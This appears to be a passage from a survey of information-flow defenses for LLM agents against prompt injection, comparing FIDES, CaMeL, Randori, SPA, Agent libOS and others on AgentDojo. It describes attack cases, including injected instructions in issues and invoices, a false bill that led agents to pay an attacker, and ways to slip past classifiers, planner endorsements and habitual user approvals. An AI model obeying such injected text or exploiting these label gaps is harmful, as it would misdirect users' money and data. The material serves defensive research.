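Microsoft acknowledges that its labels can be too conservative. Once an issue enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the issue. Microsoft is considering labels that cover single messages and labels that weaken when the framework condenses a long conversation.

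### Dropping inputs judged to have had no influence

Suppose a user asks the triage agent to summarize an issue and then change a version number in a file to 2.1. The new number comes from the user, but the context label blocks the change if the planner reads the issue first. Permissive label propagation tries to prevent this by leaving out the labels of inputs that did not influence the model's response.

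Siddiqui and colleagues proposed such a method in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (2024). As Costa and colleagues describe it, the method identifies which messages influenced a response and regenerates the response from those messages alone. The new response should be about as useful as the original, but its label comes only from the messages that remain. In the version-number example, the user's request alone should produce the same file change, which would then count as trusted.

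Generating the response again without the untrusted messages provides protection, because no wording in the new response can come directly from them. Let *T* be the trusted messages, *U* the untrusted ones and *M* the model. The original response is *M*(*T*, *U*) and the new one is *M*(*T*).

Untrusted text can still affect whether the system finds a usable response without it. If an issue changes the original response, the file change could remain untrusted and be blocked, whereas with a harmless issue it would go ahead. Two runs that differ only in untrusted text can therefore lead to different protected actions, which violates noninterference.

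The risk is greater if the analysis can also discard trusted messages. A conversation of *n* messages has 2ⁿ possible subsets, so the choice of subset can carry up to *n* bits of influence. Suppose the user asks for a $500 payment and then corrects the amount to $50. If an attacker's text caused the analysis to discard the correction, the model could issue the $500 payment after reading only trusted messages.

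*RTBAS* (Zhong and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to agents. According to Costa and colleagues, it assesses influence either by asking a language model or by using attention, the weights a model uses to combine parts of its input. Both methods only estimate influence, so an input that seems to have had little might still have changed one digit of an account number. If the language model assessing influence reads the untrusted text, it is also open to prompt injection.

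If a system kept the original response and only relaxed its label, any error by the judge could cause untrusted data to be labeled as trusted. Relaxing the label this way is endorsement, even if the system's designers call it more precise label tracking, and the judge is the downgrader. Costa and colleagues say their framework can accommodate permissive propagation, but they left it out of FIDES for simplicity.

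*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to make a similar judgment about confidential data. Its defense, FlowSeal, is designed for personal assistants that deal with outsiders. FlowSeal lets the agent plan freely, but ordinary code intercepts each attempt to write or share data. The code lets data go to recipients its owner trusts and blocks blacklisted ones. For everyone else, a separate language model checks whether the proposed output reveals anything from the private records involved. This model receives the records and the output but not the conversation, so an outsider cannot prompt it directly.

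Shim and colleagues prove that no content derived from a private record reaches an unauthorized recipient unless the checking model wrongly approves it. In their tests, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items. Hiding the conversation from the checking model also removes information it may need. For example, a reply of "yes" looks harmless on its own but can confirm a diagnosis to someone who knows the question. FlowSeal protects only confidentiality, and Shim and colleagues say that prompt injection is not their focus.

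### Agent libOS and SPA

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for long-running agents that learn new skills, write their own tools and start other agents. These agents would be hard to confine to a plan, because a plan cannot include tools that do not exist yet. The system does not require a trusted plan, so Zhang does not claim that it prevents untrusted data from redirecting control flow.

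Agent libOS instead checks each operation just before it touches a file, a remote service or another resource. The agent needs permission for that operation on that resource, and must stay within its budget and any limits set for the task. A fixed policy or a person must also approve the operation. If the operation sends data out, the destination must be cleared for data that sensitive, or a person must approve that exact transfer for one use. An operation can also require a minimum level of integrity, and approving a transfer does not waive that requirement.

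An agent can therefore give itself a new tool without gaining permission to affect existing things that it couldn't already affect. Any agent it starts cannot receive broader permissions than it has, and messages between agents keep their labels. Unlike permissive propagation, Agent libOS never drops an input's label just because the model seems not to have used that input.

Zhang says that an injected instruction can still change the agent's plan, use up its budget or cause a harmful action that the task's permissions allow. In 33 scripted tasks, none of the 119 actions that Agent libOS carried out were unauthorized, compared with 20 of the 29 carried out through a simple wrapper around the tools. The scripts chose the actions, so these results show how well the checks work but don't measure how much harm a hijacked model could do within its permissions. Agent libOS also met all its safety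 conditions in 12 runs with a real model, some with injected instructions, but Zhang tested only one model.

SPA, the system that Girrens and Wang published in August 2026, keeps the planner away from untrusted text even when an agent reuses results from earlier requests. For each request, the planner writes one complete plan before any tool runs. A checker then follows the labels through every branch and loop, and rejects the whole plan if any step would break a tool's policy. The planner never receives the reason for a rejection and cannot try again. This avoids the retry leak in CaMeL, but it also means that one unacceptable step ends the request. With flow checks on, the checker rejected the plan in about 53% of AgentDojo runs, and only about 37% reached execution.

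Girrens and Wang illustrate the danger of stored data with an example that spans two days. On Monday, a user asks an agent to retrieve an invoice and save its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a malicious instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. If the agent put the stored text into its context, its planner would be exposed to the malicious instruction.

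SPA stores the invoice with its label and shows Tuesday's planner only the data's format and a description that Monday's planner wrote before any tool had fetched the invoice. Tuesday's plan can include a step that retrieves the stored details, but they are still untrusted, so the checker rejects the plan if the payment tool requires trusted input.

Hiding stored values reduced task completion much less than enforcing the flow rules did. Girrens and Wang split the AgentDojo tasks into sequences of requests and first ran SPA without flow checks. It completed 62.5% of tasks when it hid stored values from the planner and 65.9% when it showed them. With the values hidden, turning on the flow checks reduced completion to 35.3%. Even then, later plans retrieved the earlier result in 89.9% of the cases where one was available. Showing the values raised attack success only from 0.3% to 0.6%, but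 Girrens and Wang consider the attack they used a weak test of delayed injection.

Untrusted data can still slightly affect later plans. SPA stores results only after a request finishes successfully, so if an invoice caused Monday's plan to fail, Tuesday's planner would have no description from that request.

To handle the meeting request, both systems need the same permissive rule for the calendar tool. In Agent libOS, the planner can read the emails and create an event if the tool sets no minimum integrity. In SPA, the plan can include a branch for a request, as in CaMeL, but the checker accepts it only if the tool allows untrusted input. A malicious email could still lead the Agent libOS planner to take any other action the planner's permissions allow, whereas in SPA it could only affect which planned steps run and what data they use.

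## Labels, endorsements and approvals: who may declare data trusted

SPA and Agent libOS can create an event from an outsider's email only if the calendar tool accepts untrusted input. A system could instead keep the tool's rule strict and relabel the email as trusted, but the email would then pass the integrity check of every tool, including one that sends money. Policy checks compare labels but cannot detect a wrong one, so an agent's security depends on whoever assigns or changes the labels. Depending on the design, that may be a developer, a tool provider, a classifier, the planner or the user.

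### Labels on data sources

Most labels come from code that developers write before the agent runs. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a tool can label each item it returns, or its developer can declare one integrity label for all its results. In a May 2026 post, Microsoft says that the framework treats an unlabeled tool as trusted and public, and asks whether developers would prefer a stricter default. Microsoft describes a stricter default in the framework's documentation, where results from unlabeled tools count as untrusted and public. But Microsoft also says there that an unlabeled tool's result takes the combined label of its arguments, which can differ from that default.

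Suppose a developer forgets to label a tool that fetches web pages, and the planner calls it with an address from the user's request, which is trusted and public. The three published rules label the page as follows:

| Rule for an unlabeled tool | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Default in the May 2026 post | Trusted | Public |
| Default in the documentation | Untrusted | Public |
| Combined label of the arguments, also in the documentation | Trusted | Public |

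If the page counts as trusted, an attacker only needs to control a page that the agent fetches. Microsoft intends the rule about arguments for tools that transform data, such as a text summarizer. The rule works for these tools because their results depend only on their arguments. A tool that brings in new data needs its own label, because one cannot tell from its arguments who wrote the result.

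Microsoft says the untrusted default "fails closed", but this holds only for integrity, because the default also labels the data public. If the developer of the issue-triage agent forgot to label the file-reading tool, the file of secrets would count as public, and the confidentiality limit on the comment tool would not stop the agent from posting it.

A developer can also endorse data by accident. An integrity label declared on a tool overrides the labels of the tool's inputs. If a developer declared a summarizing tool to be a trusted source, its summaries of untrusted documents would be labeled trusted, even though nothing in the code was marked as an endorsement. Microsoft advises developers to declare integrity labels only on tools that introduce data.

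Microsoft suggests testing a set of labels by running the agent with enforcement off, reading the log of calls that the policies would have blocked, and turning enforcement on once false alarms are few enough. This can reveal labels that are too strict but not a source wrongly labeled trusted, because that mistake causes no violation to log.

The framework is still changing, but Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Microsoft's notes, lists no change to the default for unlabeled tools between mid-October and mid-November. Version 1.26.0, released on November 13, lets an application supply its own function for labeling messages that other components, such as a memory store, add to the conversation. It also treats unlabeled saved messages more cautiously when reloading them.

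At the end of November, developers could not check the default in the public code repository. In a notice dated November 25, Microsoft (2026) explains that the repository was unavailable as a precaution after someone uploaded two unauthorized versions of the Python package, both containing code that steals credentials. Labels offer little protection against such code, because it runs in the same application as the code that assigns and checks them.

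### Labels supplied by tool providers

Some labels come from outside the application. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets any organization run a server offering tools to agents. Microsoft worked with GitHub to add optional labels to GitHub's MCP server. These labels mark files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and public, and those from private repositories as trusted and private.

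The rule for private repositories assumes that only trusted people can put text in them. To exploit this, an attacker would need an account with access or a route for outside text, such as a support system that files customers' messages as issues. An agent can also provide that route if its policies let it copy a public bug report into a private repository, because the next agent to read the copy will receive it as trusted.

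A wrong integrity label can also weaken confidentiality. Microsoft's sample rule for Teams checks a message's readers only if the context is untrusted. If an attacker's text arrived with a trusted label, the rule would allow the message without comparing readers or asking the user.

Microsoft writes that attackers cannot manipulate the labels its policy engine relies on. With MCP, this depends on the server being trustworthy, because the server can supply both the labels for its results and the policies for its tools. A dishonest or compromised server could label anything as trusted. For servers that supply no labels, Microsoft has released a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and the server. A developer has to write a labeling function for each tool and write or choose its policy, so someone responsible for the agent decides what to trust.

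### Authenticated senders

Labeling every email as untrusted avoids these mistakes but discards useful distinctions between senders. One AgentDojo task asks for a password-reset link from the user's mailbox. Costa and colleagues report that the planner returned the wrong link because it could not distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones. They suggest that a planner with access to the labels could return only links from trusted addresses.

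Mail servers can help establish who sent a message. Costa and colleagues mention DMARC, which lets the owner of an internet domain publish instructions for handling mail that uses that domain in its sender address but fails authentication. A successful check supports a trusted label on the sender's address. Labeling the whole message as trusted also assumes that the sender wrote all of it. That assumption fails if an attacker takes over an approved sender's account, or if an approved sender forwards or quotes the attacker's text.

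A more detailed label could record these distinctions. Costa and colleagues describe an integrity label that lists everyone who could have written a piece of data. When a program combines two pieces, the result takes the union of their lists:

{A, B, C} ∪ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}.

Each tool's policy could then specify which writers to accept, so a developer would not have to declare a source trusted for every purpose. The developer could trust a colleague to propose meetings but not to name payees. For a forwarded email, the system would still have to add the original author to the email's list of writers.

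Costa and colleagues did not use sender authentication in their tests. To get a clear baseline, they labeled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, so every attack in the benchmark arrived in correctly labeled data. They found that no injection got past the policies under these conditions, but they did not measure how often developers would assign wrong labels.

### Upgrading a document after a classifier passes it

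A system can also change a label while it runs. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted after an off-the-shelf classifier finds no prompt injection in it. The classifier would then be a downgrader, and an attacker would need one text that the classifier accepts and the planner follows.

Even a low error rate may not be enough against repeated attempts. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of hostile documents, and each miss is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* documents gets through is

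1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 63% for 100 documents. A determined attacker could do better, since anyone can obtain an off-the-shelf classifier and test texts against it in advance.

Such an upgrade would be unjustified even if the classifier made no mistakes. The classifier only detects instructions aimed at the model, whereas a trusted label means that no attacker could have written or altered the document. An invoice with a false account number could pass the classifier, and a payment tool that requires trusted arguments would then accept the number. Costa and colleagues warn that relying on probabilistic detectors and model decisions can weaken the security guarantees.

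### Endorsements written by the planner

Garby and colleagues let Randori's planner endorse data because some requests are impossible otherwise. For example, if a user asks the agent to find a friend's payment details on a website and send $50, untrusted data must reach a payment tool that requires trusted input. The planner's prompt describes each tool's security requirements and explains the endorsement command, so the planner can write a program that extracts the account number, endorses it and makes the payment. Without this command, Randori completed fewer of the banking tasks.

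Garby and colleagues argue that three things limit the risk: endorsing data cannot weaken its confidentiality, the planner writes every endorsement before it sees untrusted data, and the surrounding software can restrict or probe the endorsements. But they admit that nothing stops an over-permissive planner from endorsing freely.

The protection for confidentiality is the strongest of these because it follows from a theorem. But the theorem does not cover unwanted actions, which are the more serious danger for the banking agent, because it can make a fraudulent payment without leaking anything.

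When the planner writes endorsements before seeing the data, injected text can't cause it to add one. But if it endorses a file's contents in advance, it endorses whatever the file turns out to contain. This is how Randori made an attacker's payment in two test runs.

The planner may also endorse more than it needs. It knows which tools require trusted input, and its practice runs do not raise label errors, so they cannot show that an endorsement was unnecessary. A planner that added an endorsement before every restricted call would pass more policy checks and might complete more tasks. Garby and colleagues do not report how many of Randori's endorsements were unnecessary.

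### Restrictions on the planner's endorsements

One restriction is part of the language itself. The result of an endorsement can never be more trusted than the step that performs it:

integrity of result = integrity of step ⊔ integrity requested,

where ⊔ gives the more restrictive of the two labels. Endorsement commands in code generated from an outsider's email therefore have no effect, since that code runs as untrusted.

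This protection fails if an earlier endorsement has already marked the email as trusted. Code generated from the email would then run as trusted, and its own endorsements would work. Garby and colleagues propose preventing such a chain with an extra mark, E, that stays on any value a program has endorsed. In simplified form, their restricted command works like this:

```
robust_endorse(v):
    stop the program if v already carries E
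    return v, labeled trusted and marked E
```

Generated code may use only this version, because the parser rejects the ordinary command. The program must stop at a marked value. Branching around the value would cancel the endorsement, as it would in the version limited to a fixed list.

The mark also lets developers choose whether a tool accepts endorsed data or only trusted data that no program has endorsed. An ordinary endorsement removes this choice. A calendar tool might accept endorsed data and a payment tool might reject it, although the payment tool would then again be unable to pay a bill described in a file.

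Garby and colleagues say that the restricted command would block none of the banking agent's plans, because no plan endorses a value derived from an earlier endorsement. For the same reason, it would not have stopped the two fraudulent payments. Endorsing only values on a fixed list does not suit account numbers either. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that their rules restrict who writes an endorsement and when, but not which account number gets through.

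They instead trace the trust in that number back to the user. On this view, someone who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file has authorized it to rely on the file, and the planner's endorsement only records that decision. This is a fair reading of the request if the user knows who can change the file. Many users will not know, and the planner cannot tell from the request whether they do. As future work, Garby and colleagues suggest analyzing plans before they run.

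Garby and colleagues also compare endorsement with user confirmation. They report that TypeGuard's developers, whose similar system is written in Haskell, suggest asking users to confirm actions when a task needs data flows that no secure policy would allow. An endorsement written in advance serves the same purpose without interrupting anyone, but the planner has to approve the account number before the program has extracted it. A person asked at the moment of payment can look at the actual number.

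### Approval by the user

According to Willison, CaMeL can ask the user when a policy blocks an unfamiliar recipient. In the example of the document for Bob, the user would see the address from the meeting notes before the document was sent. This helps if the user would recognize a wrong address. But they may have asked the agent to look up the address because they did not know it, in which case they would need to check it somewhere other than the notes.

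Agent Framework blocks a call that violates a policy unless the developer configures it to ask the user for approval. Microsoft recommends blocking for production systems and low-trust environments, and approval for interactive use, development and testing. The approval request names the tool and the label that caused the violation, and the user can override the block or reject the call. Overriding the block endorses or declassifies data for that call, depending on which rule the call broke.

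Microsoft calls these approvals coarse and wants to explain better why the user is being asked. For example, when the triage agent tries to post the file of secrets, the user learns that the comment tool is about to run in a private context. The user expects comments, because replying to issues is part of the agent's job. Unless the application also displays the text of the comment, the request looks much like one for a legitimate reply that the agent wrote after reading private code.

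GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has an experimental version of the same mechanism. It opens a dialog when a call fails a policy, but so far it covers only selected tools from GitHub's server. Microsoft's sample rule for Teams gives a better idea of what such a request could contain. In an untrusted context, the rule works out who would gain access to the information:

new readers = channel members − people already allowed to read it.

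If there are no new readers, the message goes out without an approval request. Otherwise, the user gets a request that lists the new readers. The sample lists them by account identifier, a long string of letters and digits, so a usable dialog would have to show names instead.

### Whether people will read the requests

Willison has little confidence in approval because he expects many users to habitually click OK on everything. Costa and colleagues also warn of this confirmation fatigue, and add that approval requests expose users to social engineering, in which an attacker deceives the person instead of the software.

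Microsoft accepts much of this criticism. It writes that requiring people to approve every consequential action scales poorly and makes them less vigilant. It argues that labels let the agent handle routine calls alone and consult the user only when it matters, for example when an action would reveal information to someone new. The request can then show where untrusted data came from, or what the agent would share and with whom. Microsoft also cites its own earlier research as evidence that information-flow control reduces the need for human intervention. The post itself has no figures on how often a labeled agent asks for approval or how carefully people answer.

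Asking for approval less often would help, but a user could still learn to approve requests by habit. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 consequential calls, and an injection causes one of them. If the agent asks about every call, one request in 1,000 is dangerous. If labels let 950 of the harmless calls through without approval, the user sees 50 requests, one of them dangerous. The user has far less to read, but clicking OK without reading would still be right 49 times out of 50. The explanation in the request therefore matters as much as the number of requests.

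The tests in *Trident* covered only two extremes. A few attacks succeeded when the user granted every request, and none did when the user never missed an attack. Real users presumably fall somewhere in between, but the tests don't show where because they involved no real users.

Imprecise labels also make an agent ask for approval more often. If approval is on in Agent Framework and the planner has read an untrusted issue, every later call to a tool that does not accept untrusted contexts triggers a request, even if the issue did not influence the call. These extra requests are the most likely to get users into the habit of clicking OK.

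Repeated requests can have the same effect. According to Releasebot, a November 2026 update to Agent Framework's sample code gives the model an explicit reason not to retry a call that the user has rejected. Other updates that month limited what an approval covers. One ties each approval to a particular stored call. Another, for agents that use GitHub Copilot, treats a session-wide approval to visit a web address as permission for a single visit, unless the developer names the domain it should cover. Broader approvals interrupt users less often, but they let later calls through without review.

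Microsoft expects planners to cause fewer unnecessary requests if they know the labels and policies in advance. For example, a planner that knew the rule for posting comments could avoid opening a private file it did not need. Giving the planner this information is safer than letting it relabel data. A FIDES planner cannot endorse anything itself, so it can avoid a violation only by choosing different steps, whereas Randori's planner could also add an endorsement.

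## What the relaxations gain and lose in tests

Most published tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. In these tests, exceptions let agents complete many more tasks. Few attacks exploit the exceptions, but most of the attacks tested were not designed to do so.

### How AgentDojo scores an agent

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, introduced the benchmark with 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file. Each of the four environments also has attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment and plants the malicious instruction in data that the agent reads during the task. For the office, travel, banking and Slack environments, this gave

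40 × 6 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 + 21 × 5 = 629 pairs.

The benchmark has since grown to over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Ordinary code scores each run, for example by checking whether money moved, because a language model acting as judge might itself obey the injected instruction.

An agent's utility is the share of user tasks it completes correctly, and the attack success rate is the share of pairs of user task and attacker's goal in which that goal is met. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that existing attacks are mostly generic and that a defense can stop a particular attack without being robust. They want researchers to add attacks adapted to each defense.

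### FIDES with and without policy checks

Costa and colleagues tested three planners in 2025 with GPT-4o and o1, models that newer ones have long since replaced. The basic planner reads every tool result. The variable-passing planner is FIDES without the quarantined model or the tool for opening variables. The table gives the percentage of tasks each planner completed when there was no attack, with GPT-4o first and o1 second:

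| Planner | Policy checks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 75.0, 70.0 | 70.0, 82.0 | 98.8, 96.2 | 93.3, 87.6 |
| Basic | On | 37.0, 48.0 | 73.0, 75.0 | 37.5, 37.5 | 20.0, 17.1 |
| Variable-passing | Off | 47.5, 24.5 | 43.0, 2.0 | 57.4, 28.8 | 38.1, 17.2 |
| Variable-passing | On | 48.0, 26.0 | 44.0, 4.0 | 56.3, 33.8 | 35.2, 17.1 |
| FIDES | Off | 63.5, 77.5 | 50.0, 75.0 | 65.0, 78.8 | 63.8, 79.0 |
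| FIDES | On | 59.0, 64.5 | 41.0, 68.0 | 52.5, 56.2 | 47.6, 54.3 |

With checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1, averaged over the four environments, but it still completed far fewer than an unprotected agent. With GPT-4o, hiding data lowered completion by about 24 points and the policy checks lowered it by another 11, mostly because the model often mishandled variables. With o1, the better model, the checks became the main obstacle, lowering completion by 17 points, while hiding data lowered it by only about 6.

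A better model can do little about the rest, because many of the banking and Slack tasks are data-dependent. If FIDES completed every data-independent task and no others, it would score 56.2% in banking and 57.1% on Slack. With o1 it scored 56.2% and 54.3%. Some of its successes may have been lucky, because AgentDojo also counts correct guesses as successes. In one banking task, the variable-passing planner identified a New Year's gift without reading any descriptions, because only one payment was dated January 1.

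On travel tasks, the basic planner lost little or no performance when the checks were on, because many of these tasks need only tools that the permissive policies allow in an untrusted context. Travel tasks also had the most attacks that AgentDojo scored as successful despite the checks.

### What the zero-attack result covers

Costa and colleagues report the number of successful injections as AgentDojo scored them and again after reviewing each one by hand:

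| Planner | Checks off: scored, after review | Checks on: scored, after review |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 160, 152 | 20, 0 |
| Variable-passing | 12, 0 | 14, 0 |
| FIDES | 23, 21 | 3, 0 |

(The published figures for the basic planner with checks on add up to 18, although the paper gives the total as 20.)

Some of the removed cases were scoring errors. One Slack attack counts as successful once the agent requests the invitation tool, even if the policy then blocks the call. The others were the permitted actions and altered replies that Costa and colleagues do not count as injections.

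The labeling rule also made zero successful attacks likely, because it marked as untrusted every field that a benchmark attack targeted. The FIDES planner could obey an injection only after opening one of these fields, which made its context untrusted and blocked tools such as bank transfers. The result therefore shows that the software applied its rules correctly and that the rules covered the benchmark's harmful goals, but not how well the agent would resist an attack through a field wrongly marked as trusted.

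The same rule affects the utility figures. The banking planner could read amounts and dates because no attack used those fields. A developer who did not know the attacks in advance might have hidden more fields from it, so the agent would have completed fewer tasks. But the rule also marked every email body as untrusted, even those from colleagues, so a system that authenticated senders might complete more.

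### Endorsement in the banking tasks

Garby and colleagues tested Randori, whose planner can endorse data in advance, on the 16 banking tasks. They also reran CaMeL with its policies on and off. Each agent attempted every task three times, and the table gives the percentage completed without attacks, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori, with endorsement | 75.0 ± 18.9 | 75.0 ± 20.0 | 64.6 ± 22.0 |
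| Randori, without endorsement | Not tested | 62.5 ± 24.2 | 54.2 ± 23.3 |
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7 ± 23.4 | Not tested | 70.8 ± 21.4 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5 ± 26.6 | Not tested | 37.5 ± 26.6 |

The intervals are wide because there are only 16 tasks, and repeating a task adds little independent evidence. The intervals for Randori with and without endorsement overlap heavily, so the scores alone are weak evidence that endorsement helps.

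The tasks are better evidence, because in three of them the agent must read a file and then take an action that requires trusted data. File contents are untrusted, so without endorsement no plan can complete these tasks, however good the model is. They account for 9 of the 48 runs with each model. Without endorsement, Qwen had 6 fewer successful runs and MiMo had 5 fewer. Drops smaller than 9 are plausible because two of the three tasks were hard even with endorsement.

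Randori completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies on, but endorsement explains only part of that gap. Without endorsement, Randori still scored 54.2% with MiMo, compared with CaMeL's 37.5%, though the intervals for these scores also overlap. Some of the difference may arise because Randori enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies.

Attacks succeeded in 2 of Randori's 1,296 attacked runs. Both runs used GPT-5.2, the model that Garby and colleagues did not test without endorsement. With Qwen and MiMo, no attack on Randori succeeded, whether or not it could endorse data. The test therefore did not directly measure how much endorsement weakens security, although the rules imply that both successful attacks would have failed without it.

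### Attacks stopped by the plan and by the labels

An agent that plans before it reads any data resists many attacks without checking a label. For example, if the user asks for a summary of recent transactions, the plan contains no payment that an injection could redirect. Garby and colleagues put 97 of the 144 banking pairs, or 67%, in this category. In the other 47, the plan already contains the calls an attacker needs, so whether the attack succeeds might depend on the labels.

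With policies off, CaMeL's only defense is the plan. In the first category, attacks succeeded in one completed run with each model, both times through the plan that carried out whatever a file instructed. In the second category, attacks succeeded in none of 141 runs with GPT-5.2 and 3 of 141 with MiMo. Turning the policies on stopped all of these attacks but cut MiMo's completion rate from 70.8% to 37.5%.

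The test probably understates how much the policies help, so the trade may not be as poor as it looks. An attack in the second category can fail simply because the quarantined model ignores a generic injection. A more persuasive injection might succeed against the model, but the policies would still block the attack.

This division does not apply to agents that choose tools after reading untrusted text. Without a fixed plan, any attack could add a tool call, so the outcome for all 144 pairs would depend on the policies or on the model's own resistance.

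### Paying as a false file instructs

In both successful attacks on Randori, the attacker put a false bill in the file the user had asked the agent to pay from.

Compare a run in which the file holds a genuine bill with one in which it holds the false one. In both, the request is trusted, the file is untrusted and the account number comes from the file. A policy that considers only the tool and the labels receives the same input each time, so

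decision(payment, labels of genuine bill) = decision(payment, labels of false bill).

The policy must allow both payments or block both. Randori's endorsement allows both, while FIDES blocks both once its planner has read the file. More detailed labels would help only if they recorded a difference between the two files, such as who last edited each one. Otherwise, the agent needs separate evidence, such as a record of the account it paid last month or confirmation from a user who recognizes the number.

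According to Garby and colleagues, the same payment was one of two successful injections in CaMeL's original tests. The other came from a travel task in which the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's text-matching check counted the quotation as a successful injection. That check also caused the only failure of Tacit, an agent system written in Scala. Costa and colleagues excluded a similar case. Garby and colleagues conclude that four independent systems have reached the same limit of information-flow defenses.

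However, the false bill, which succeeded against Randori and CaMeL, sends money to an attacker, while the quoted reviews may do no harm if the user asked to see them.

### Newer models and forced injections

Slack tasks show a similar loss of utility. In figures quoted by Garby and colleagues, TypeGuard completed 15 of the 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives newer results for TypeGuard, now called ELBA. Its agents write Haskell programs and can choose tools after reading untrusted data, but each read lowers their privileges to those of the data's source.

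With Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, the two systems completed the following numbers of tasks:

| System | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|
| ELBA | 14 to 18 of 21 | 8 to 10 of 21 |
| CaMeL | 13 to 17 of 21 | 4 to 6 of 21 |

Even with newer models, agents still perform worse under the policies than without them. ELBA does better largely because it lets agents react to what they read, but it takes about three times as long to run as CaMeL.

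Neither system let through any of the 105 Slack attacks, even with policies off. The stock attacks have become too weak to show what the policies add. Zhou and colleagues therefore forced the injections to work. Whenever a model in ELBA received data containing an attack, they removed the user's task from its prompt and left only the data, so that the model would follow the attacker's instructions. They ran the 105 pairs seven times with each model, for 735 runs:

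| Model | Attacks resisted, policies off and on | Tasks completed, policies off and on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 57.8%, 100% | 71.2%, 47.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 62.6%, 100% | 75.8%, 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.5%, 100% | 75.9%, 46.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 73.5%, 100% | 67.2%, 40.0% |

This result is better evidence for the policies than the earlier zeros, because it does not depend on the model recognizing an attack. The test still uses the benchmark's five Slack goals and assumes correct labels. An attacker who knew the policies could choose a harmful action that they allow.

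*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that two defenses based on prompting let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's stock attacks but more than 95% of attacks adapted to the defense. Those defenses rely on the model to resist the attack, so the figures do not apply to policy checks, which do not depend on an attack's wording. The figures are more relevant to the exceptions, where a quarantined model extracts an account number or answers yes or no.

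*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the paper on Tacit, tests confidentiality separately. Tacit's compiler rejects programs that could reveal classified data, but an agent can still have a trusted model summarize a secret file and save the summary without the agent seeing either. With this protection, no secret reached the agent's output in 131 trials with each of two models. Without it, secrets leaked in 2 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11 with MiniMax M2.5. Because the agent could do its work without reading the secrets, protection did not lower task completion, which was 99.2% for Sonnet and 90.0% for MiniMax.

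On the four standard AgentDojo environments, Tacit blocked all but one injection in 963 trials with each of two models, and its utility was comparable to CaMeL's.

### Finer rules and human approval

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies on the same GPT-4o agent. One, like FIDES, blocks consequential calls once the context is untrusted. The other checks whether the user requested the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source, so a call can go ahead even after the agent has read untrusted text.

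| Policy | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that took effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Rule based on the context | 33.2% | 0.3% |
| Rule based on the action and its target | 62.5% | 0.2% |

All three versions also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defense built into AgentDojo. The more detailed rule nearly doubled utility with no measurable loss of security, and the attacks that still succeeded affected only the agent's final reply. The 33.2% comes from a test of AgentDojo's ordinary agent rather than the FIDES planner, so it does not measure FIDES itself.

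*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* argues that most such comparisons overrate unprotected agents, because in practice an agent without reliable defenses often has to ask the user before every consequential action. Under that rule, a basic agent using o3-mini completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks with no human approval. Adding labels raised this to 35.5%, and FIDES reached 50.1%. Prudentia, a version of FIDES that knows the policies and can ask the user to endorse data, reached 59.1%.

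When the user could approve blocked calls, FIDES with o4-mini completed 75.7% of tasks and needed an average of 36.8 approvals across all the tasks it completed. Prudentia completed 73.2% and needed 19.2 approvals or endorsements.

User approval also helps agents that work in a command shell complete tasks. When Kim and colleagues blocked every policy violation in Flowsh instead of asking the user, the completion rate fell from 88.2% to 58.8% on knowledge tasks and from 67.8% to 61.8% on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work.

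Prudentia saves the most effort when one endorsement replaces many approvals. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. In the tests, the user always decides correctly, so the results measure the saved effort but not the effect of mistakes. If a user endorses the email without noticing that one item is malicious, the agent will carry out that item without asking again.

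## Trusted processes and guards in earlier secure systems

Designers of military computers in the 1970s also started from a strict flow rule and then exempted certain programs and people from it. They wanted one machine to serve users with different clearances at the same time, which the military calls multilevel security. Without it, an organization had to keep a separate computer for each level or purge the machine between sessions. Purging took many hours a day, according to Ford Aerospace's *Secure Minicomputer Operating System (KSOS) Final Report* (1981).

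### Why multilevel systems needed exemptions

Most of these systems followed rules that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed at the MITRE Corporation for the US Air Force. As Landwehr (1981), in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, explains, each file has a classification, and each running program has a security level no higher than its user's clearance. Two rules govern access:

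- **Simple security property:** a program may read a file only if the program's level is at least as high as the file's.
- **\*-property** (pronounced "star property"): a program may write to a file only if the file's level is at least as high as the program's.

Information can therefore move up or stay at its own level, but never move down.

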